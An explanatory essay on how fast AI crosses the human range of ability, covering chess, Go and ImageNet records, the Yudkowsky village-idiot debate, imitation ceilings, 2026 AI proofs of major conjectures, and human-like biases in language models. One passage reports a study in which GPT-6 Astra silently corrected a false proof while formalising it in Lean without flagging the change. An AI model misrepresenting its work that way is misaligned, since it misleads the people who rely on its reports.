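- **Humans really are far beyond other animals.** On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the journey would then lie inside the human range.

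In support of the last idea, Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains was 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. He acknowledges that brain size is a crude guide to intelligence. He also sees the idea as bad news, because if evolution stretched human intelligence that far in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

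### Years below the range and years inside it

These explanations matter less if the crossing can be timed directly, and AI Impacts (2020) did that for several tasks. Chess has the best records because players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, so a player with a 400-point lead can expect about 91%. A beginner is rated around 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

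According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, from about 1957, already had a rating of around 800. That figure is rough because it comes from a graph for which Moravec gave no source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Computers had therefore spent about 49 years inside the human range and almost no time below it. Counting only to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, would still give about 40 years, though winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

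The ratings also show that computers kept improving at close to their usual pace as they passed the best human players. The best programs gained an average of about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the top program was rated 3558.

Progress in Go looks much more sudden if one starts measuring late. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone handicap, and that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In January 2016, after DeepMind published its work on AlphaGo, an expert consulted for the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) judged that superhuman play was probably within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 that March. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October DeepMind announced a version, trained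 without human games, that won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a gain of about 360 points, which had taken chess programs more than eight years.

Those two years were the last part of a much longer crossing. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, so crossing the whole human range took more than 30 years. Someone who followed the programs' ratings could have predicted roughly when they would pass the best humans. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, about a year too early.

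AI Impacts applied the same method to other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, and the end to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) could follow machines at that computer game only to high professional level, which DeepMind's AlphaStar reached in 2018.

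Programs crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that they have to sort into categories, with up to five guesses for each picture. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, while the better of two trained annotators in an earlier study had a rate of 5.1%. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015.

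| Task | Years below the human range | Years inside it | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | 1957–2006 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | Before 1987 to 2017 |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 | About 1956–1994 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 20, to high professional level | 1998–2018 |
| ImageNet | Over 14 | 3 | 2012–2015 |

In the four games, machines spent longer inside the human range than below it, the opposite of the pattern in Yudkowsky's diagram. ImageNet fits the diagram, but its human range may be artificially narrow. Nobody trains for years to classify photographs, so the best possible human performance is unknown. A medical case suggests that crossing even the top part of a range can take a long time. In 1996, a program that looked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina caught more cases than the average specialist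 but also raised more false alarms. According to the dates in Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, it took another twenty years for a program to match specialists on both measures.

The sample favours tasks on which machines took a long time to cross the human range. AI Impacts had not studied arithmetic, for example, where nobody remembers a long contest because machines beat people almost from the start. Board games also reward years of practice, and AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently because training affects it less.

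### The choice of scale and of the weak human

The choice of scale can change whether the human range of chess ability looks narrow, but not how many years programs took to get from a rating of 800 to 2882. Early chess programs examined possible sequences of moves. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 30. A program that looks six moves ahead is then 810,000 times as powerful as one that looks two moves ahead when measured in positions examined, but three times as powerful when measured in moves. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that exponential growth in computing power therefore gave such programs only steady growth in how many moves ahead they could look.

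We can infer from a narrow human range that AI will cross it quickly, but only if AI advances at a fairly steady rate on the scale used to measure that range. Yudkowsky measured the distance between brain designs, and nobody has shown that AI progress is steady on that scale. AI Impacts prefers to measure the effort needed to build a machine of a given ability. That is the right quantity for a forecast, but researchers can measure it only after they have built the machine.

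Both sides can cite the same numbers. A commenter in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of a thousand people in abilities that have a natural unit, including running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. The commenter considers this range narrow, and it is narrow on a scale that runs from viruses to imaginary galactic minds. But if the worst person scores 1, the best scores 3, and a machine improves steadily from 0, the machine will spend twice as long inside the human range as below it.

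Alexander ran into this problem with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). There may be no single scale to choose. Even drawing intelligence as a curve that rises over time assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject.

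The lower end of the range is just as hard to define. Some people are in a coma and fail every task, so the full human range reaches down to zero. In chess, the choice of weak human changes the time needed to cross the range by decades. At the average pace of 43 points a year, programs would have needed 49 years to reach Rybka's rating from a beginner's, about 33 from an average player's, and about 16 from a professional's. A chess beginner is also a poor stand-in for Yudkowsky's "village idiot", since most beginners are people of ordinary intelligence who have not practised. Yudkowsky's claim is about differences between minds, so testing it with chess would require comparing people who had all trained equally hard, and their ratings would span a narrower range than the one in the records.

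### Language models in the human range

Language models test the claim better than game programs do, because one model can attempt thousands of different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship a record 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 41 points in three and a half years. Epoch found that it had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

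The index doesn't mark where a weak human or Einstein would score, so it gives the speed v in the formula W/v but not the width W. Suppose o1 was at the bottom of the human range. If Astra is still below the top, the range is more than 24 points wide and crossing it takes more than 20 months. If Astra has already passed the top, the crossing took less than 20 months.

Mathematics offers clearer markers. In the summer of 2025, two systems built on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That July, Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared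 the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. AI had gone from the top of school mathematics to the top of this test in about 14 months.

The two scores do not come from identical problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Corrections on that scale could account for part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but hardly for most of it. It is harder to say where Tier 4 lies in the human range. Its problems come from so many specialities that few mathematicians could solve most of them alone, and a perfect score may be beyond any individual. But each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The test does not measure the ability to choose questions worth asking or to develop theories whose value takes years to become clear, which great mathematicians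 also need.

### The dispute of 2025

These results came after the main argument over whether Yudkowsky had been wrong. In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the diagram of the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of youthful idealism, but said it was still only about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He added that models had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1 (both from 2024), and that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this.

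Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded that he had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong. He thought this had become steadily clearer over eight years and that they had never publicly faced it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant. Scholl read the 2008 essay as being about how far intelligence could extend above humans, and he thought nothing since had provided evidence on that question. Shlegeris conceded that he had been careless. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, and that he had not been referring to the space above Einstein.

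Some participants in the discussion defended the diagram by pointing to the training method. One argued that pretraining on the internet quickly brings a model to the level of ordinary writing because ordinary writing is plentiful. On this account, progress then slows because good examples of brilliant thinking are rare, not because the gap between ordinary and brilliant minds is wide. Another participant replied that measured performance had kept rising smoothly as developers moved beyond pretraining, if anything a little faster than before. Epoch's index and the mathematics results both rose quickly in the following year, which favours this reply.

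A second defence was that language models had never been at the level of the village idiot. They know far more than any person and may use that knowledge to make up for weak reasoning. A system that reasoned as people do might still cross the human range in days. Nobody can rule this out yet, but if current models do not count as being in the human range, their progress cannot support the claim either, and nobody can check the diagram's prediction until a different kind of AI exists.

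No one has measured the space above human intelligence, so the evidence so far doesn't confirm or refute Yudkowsky's point about it. The inference that AI will cross the human range within days or weeks, because human brains are so similar, has failed wherever researchers could date a crossing. The quickest crossing, on ImageNet, took three years. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is the 28 months between GPT-4o's release and Astra's score on FrontierMath, though that period may not cover the whole range.

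A weaker version of the claim has held up better. Chess programs spent nearly half a century in the human range and almost no time below it. General AI systems, by contrast, took more than 70 years to reach the bottom of the range, if Yudkowsky's reading of GPT-4o is right, and within three years they were solving research-level mathematics problems. That is very fast by the standard of chess or Go. Three years was still long enough for developers to release several generations of models and for outside researchers to test each one, but a government that needed three years to pass a law in response would have been too late.

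## Whether human level is a ceiling

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the best human players. But their programmers built them to search for good moves, whereas language models first learn to predict what people have written, so a skeptic can deny that chess is much evidence about language models. If there is a ceiling at human level, early advanced systems will stay near that level, as proponents of the human-likeness argument expect, and the underestimation argument fails at its fourth step, the claim that nothing holds progress at that level. Skeptics have looked for a ceiling in the data that systems learn from, the tasks they attempt, and the nature of intelligence.

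### Predicting people and copying them

The argument from data is that a system trained to copy people can do no better than the people it copies. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) responds that language models such as OpenAI's GPT series learn to predict text, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer picks two primes and multiplies them. The model is given the product first, so it can only predict the primes by factoring the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

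Suppose the primes have three digits. A network that cannot factor has to spread its probability over roughly the 143 three-digit primes, so its training penalty for the first prime is about 7 bits (log₂ 143). A network that can factor has only two candidates, so its penalty is one bit. Training therefore keeps pushing the network towards factoring, even though nobody who wrote such a list needed that skill. Yudkowsky accepts that no GPT will manage this with very large primes, but he argues that the pressure to improve doesn't end at the writer's level.

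Ordinary text has the same property. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, while a network that has read only their description of the method must work out what they probably found. A writer may spend days on a passage that the network has to predict fragment by fragment, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires understanding that person well.

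Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human. They pointed out that being human is not a task with a fixed standard, and that people also face many problems that nobody solves perfectly. The best possible score on a task also does not show how close a particular network will come to it, since that depends on the network's size and design. These objections leave intact the narrower claim that human authorship of the training text does not by itself cap what a network can learn. The network may still stop short of human level for other reasons.

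A network could also learn more than it shows. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce that person's errors. If she plays a mediocre chess player convincingly, the audience sees mediocre chess. A model trained only to predict text will tend to answer a question as the text's probable author would have, so developers need some further step to get better answers.

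### Students that beat their teachers

One such step is to change how the model chooses among its predictions. A setting called the temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model picks each option with its predicted probability. As τ approaches 0, the chance that it picks the most likely option approaches one.

Suppose that weak chess players in a certain position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that predicts these players perfectly will find the best move 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, about 73% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost every time as τ approaches 0. Lowering the temperature favors the players' most common move, which is the best one here because their mistakes are spread over six moves. If the players instead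 all made the same mistake 60% of the time, a model at a temperature near 0 would make that mistake almost every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea by training small language models on real players' games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on players rated below 1000, another below 1300 and a third below 1500. The training data contained the written moves and the result of each game, but no board or rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The low temperature helped little in most positions and a great deal in a few, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

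Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified setting, no model can surpass its best teacher at a temperature of 1. A perfect predictor at that temperature gets the average of its teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the best of those scores. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because stronger players agree more often about what to play. In the researchers' view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

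This experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform its teachers, but it gives little reason to expect machines to move far beyond the best humans. Removing the teachers' errors cannot produce an idea that none of them had, and Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert. The method also worked worst with the strongest teachers. Someone who believes in an imitation ceiling could still reasonably hold that it lies a little above the best humans, at the level of a very careful committee of them.

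### Learning without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero avoided that ceiling by using no human games at all. It began with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and a network whose numbers were random. It then improved by repeating a cycle:

1. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, p, and estimates the result of the game as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
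2. A search program uses these guesses to explore promising lines of play, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way and records each result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, so that v moves towards the actual result and p towards what the search found.

After each cycle, the network can predict without search more of what it previously needed search to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. Human games were useful but not necessary for reaching superhuman play in Go. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), notes that DeepMind first reached that level using human games and then did so again purely through self-play.

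Self-play works in board games because a computer can simulate the game exactly and determine who won, which is not true of most human work. For such work, developers often reward a language model according to a person's opinion of its answer. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argued that this brings the ceiling back, because the system cannot discover a strategy that its human judges fail to appreciate. They wanted rewards to come from what happens after the system acts, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate.

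Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code, provides a reward of this kind for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms of logic, so a system can try a proof, learn whether it works, and try again without a person reading it. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech report from e15, reports that AI companies value such proofs as training data because they contain no hidden errors, unlike most text that models generate.

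### OpenAI's mathematics

The results of autumn 2026 tested the imitation ceiling much more severely than weak chess players could. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more hours writing it in Lean.

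OpenAI picked a problem that was already attracting attention. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected the Navier-Stokes problem to be the next Millennium problem solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of its rival Anthropic. The proof uses "forcing", which Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes as a smooth push on the fluid from outside. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

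Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it. The Lean version gave them reason to trust the theorem, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean version is not a translation of the paper. One estimate in the paper bounds the solution of a differential equation using four extra derivatives of the equation's input, while the nearest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

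Bastounis and colleagues show with a small example how this can happen. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was sound, but the original argument was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains such an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

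In early October, OpenAI released more than 700 preprints, which are papers that have not yet gone through peer review. As e15 tells it, they settled 16 problems on which Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, had worked for years. On 26 October the company announced three more results:

- **The Kakeya conjecture**, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs in order to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number.
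- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis**, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI claims to have disproved it.
- **Yang–Mills existence**, half of another Millennium problem. It asks whether the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis.

OpenAI published the first two arguments so that experts could start working through them. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof of the third while five outside physicists assessed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code correspond to the stated problem, and they published the code. They did not claim to understand the written proof fully. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains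 open.

A still larger result came from outside OpenAI. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

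These proofs make an imitation ceiling hard to believe in. No human text contained them, and some of the problems had defeated the best mathematicians for decades or longer. The systems did learn from human work, though. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban might have completed it by the 1990s. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap, which has no such groundwork, is still far off.

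Witten's remark suggests that sheer labour may explain some of the success. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Perhaps no single agent had an insight beyond the reach of a very good mathematician. Even so, safety planners have to consider what the whole system can do, and it did what no group of people had done, for the price of one large research project. OpenAI put the cost to a customer at $15 million, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an outside estimate of about $22 million.

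### Limits in the task

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that most progress, unlike proving a theorem, requires new measurements. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, he writes, because the papers do not contain enough data. Somebody must run new experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to check them against the real thing.

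Kelly is right that such limits exist, but they limit how fast anyone can learn about the world and do not stop a machine from getting more out of the same data than people do. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Shah and colleagues consider it more accurate than the most capable scientists. It could not have learned this without the structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, but it went well beyond what people had managed with the same structures.

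Chance also limits how accurate forecasts can be. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p on the available evidence and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². With p = 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and averages 0.21, a good one who says 0.6 averages 0.22, and someone who always says 0.5 averages 0.25. Even a superintelligence with the same evidence could improve on the good forecaster by only 0.01. It could do much better by finding evidence that others had missed, because that would change p. If the new evidence raised p to 0.95, the best possible average would fall to less than 0.05.

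The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the limit in both tasks, unlike in chess.

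These strict terms determine which results count. An AI that wins a forecasting tournament may not have faced a trained team with good tools, and luck can strongly affect the results of a single season. Many tournaments also mix questions about elections with questions about prices or sport. An AI that raises more money for charity than professional fundraisers would show superhuman skill at a valuable task, but many donors would deny that they had acted against their own interests. Such results would weaken the general idea that people are close to the limit of persuasion or forecasting, even if they did not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded.

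If the prediction is right, it would rule out some dangers, such as an AI that can talk anyone into anything. But it would not limit AI to human level in every field, because a system could be no better than people at forecasting elections and still be far better at mathematics or breaking into computers.

### Whether general superhuman intelligence makes sense

Kelly also doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. He thinks of intelligence as many separate abilities, and points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Engineers cannot improve every ability at once, so he expects a machine that does everything to lose to specialised ones. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. Kelly expects AI to follow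 the same pattern and become "extra-human", meaning different from us but not superior. He also rejects the human-likeness argument, because he expects minds that run on silicon to think in unhuman ways.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem. He held that the human mind is suited to human bodies and lives, and that much of what people can do comes from their upbringing and from civilisation's stock of language, books and tools. He thought a better brain alone would achieve little, because most people are not limited mainly by their brains.

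Yudkowsky replied that year that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those of worlds without any regularities. The actual world has many, and a mind that is good at finding them can succeed at tasks it never evolved for. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have flown to the Moon, though none of their ancestors needed to. Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss, but developers start their systems off with much of what civilisation has accumulated. A language model is trained on far more books than any person has read, and an agent can use many human tools.

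Kelly's argument works against the claim that all minds fall on one line, but superintelligence in the sense used here requires only that a system greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. That does not depend on how the tasks are weighted, just as an athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of the decathlon wins under any scoring system. Kelly must also claim that no machine will ever outperform humans at nearly every task, and his reason is that generality reduces performance. That was a fair summary of AI in 2017, when the best Go program could only play Go.

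Shah and colleagues assume the opposite, that AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable human at a task. The first of their three supporting claims is that machines have already surpassed people at several tasks. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, against Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882, so its expected score against him at his peak would be 98.8% of the points. They also cite Go, shogi, protein structures and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson won in 2011. These cases rule out a ceiling that applies to every task. But all of them have a clear measure of success, so they are weaker evidence about work in which experts disagree over what counts as good.

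Shah and colleagues next argue that AI systems are becoming more general, which answers Kelly's point about specialised machines. OpenAI's o1 did as well as the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying test for the national mathematical olympiad and beat people with doctorates on graduate-level science questions. Shah and colleagues admitted in 2025 that general systems were still well below experts at many tasks. Since then, the general model GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of a research-level mathematics test, and it can also write software and hold a conversation, so generality has weakened performance on individual tasks less than Kelly expected.

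Finally, they report that they looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", and its weight depends on how thoroughly they searched. But the best-known skeptics do not give a reason either. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, but he does not explain why they would be. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in a forager's diet. A data centre has neither constraint, so its limits would match ours only by coincidence.

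## Whether current systems think like people

A machine could pass human level and still think much as people do. The second step of the human-likeness argument says that systems trained on human output share human ways of thinking, and researchers can now check this in actual models. A model can resemble a person at three levels:

- Behaviour: it gives similar answers, makes similar mistakes and finds the same problems hard.
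- Internal representations: the patterns of activity inside it treat the same things as alike or different.
- Procedure: it gets from the question to the answer by similar steps.

Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next. For example, two programs can store names in the same form and sort them into the same order, while one inserts the names one at a time and the other splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell the programs apart, but the time each took on longer lists would give a clue. For the same reason, psychologists study errors and response times as well as answers.

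### Belief and logic

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the premises guarantee the conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students, but many people accept the argument. They are much less likely to accept an argument with the same structure if it concludes that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

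*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on new problems of this kind. The models, which included PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. People and models answered more accurately when the logically correct answer was believable. They also tended to get the same individual arguments wrong, and the models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

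The models resembled people less on the Wason selection task, a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7. People tend to pick D and 3, the two symbols the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often and solved the puzzle more often, but they were more likely than people to pick a card like F, which cannot break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their scoring method somewhat affected which errors the models made.

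Belief affects the strongest newer models much less. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much more accurate each model was when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, with gaps under 2 points in the best models and as high as 46.9 in the weaker ones. However, half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and the researchers grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. There is nothing to believe or disbelieve in a nonsense conclusion, so a gap on those items can show only that a model leans towards calling arguments invalid.

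Written reasoning also reduces the effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, compared models that answered at once with the same models after they had written out a chain of thought. For Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the accuracies were:

| Type of argument | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
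|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When the model answered at once, an unhelpful conclusion lowered its score by about 36 points on valid arguments and 6 on invalid ones, an average of 21. When it wrote out its reasoning, the average drop was less than 2 points. Time to think helps people too. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15% of participants were the only ones who beat chance on realistic versions of the card puzzle.

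Judged only by the average in the table, Qwen3-14B appears to have the human bias, but its errors are mostly of a different kind. People's main error is to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, which the model did only 9% of the time. Its main error was to reject good arguments for unbelievable conclusions, which it did 39% of the time.

### Answers that are probable as text

Models also make mistakes that few people would make. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. The same steps decode any message, so accuracy should not depend on whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable as text and 13% when it was improbable. When GPT-4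 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way developers train these models. A system built for next-word prediction, or autoregression, will lean towards probable text even when the task has nothing to do with probability. In one decoding test, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person decoding letter by letter might get a few letters wrong, but would be unlikely to produce a different, fluent sentence.

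OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured its accuracy on shift ciphers at 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable. o1 also wrote longer chains of thought for improbable answers. On an easier task, building acronyms from the first or second letter of each word, it was almost perfect on both versions but used far more text for the less usual second-letter one. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old, and their scores don't show what current models can decode. But the o1 result suggests that measuring how much text a model writes, as well as its accuracy, can reveal the influence of next-word prediction even when the model no longer makes errors.

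The same tendency could explain part of the human-like belief effect, since a believable conclusion is usually also more probable text. Lampinen and colleagues consider two possible origins of the effect. Models may copy the bad inferences that people write down, or they may learn that true statements are more common in text than false ones, because knowing this helps them predict text. In the second case, a model would share a human bias without having inherited it from people, and the same cause would make it fail at ciphers in a way people do not.

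### A model of people in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to reproduce human behaviour. They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them out as text. They then took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training adjusted only the new numbers, and only to improve Centaur's predictions of what the participants chose.

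Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose records they had held back from training. They scored its predictions with the −log p penalty that developers use in pretraining, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, models that psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. These scores mean that the models typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on tasks outside its training data. In one, which added a third option to a familiar two-option game, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98.

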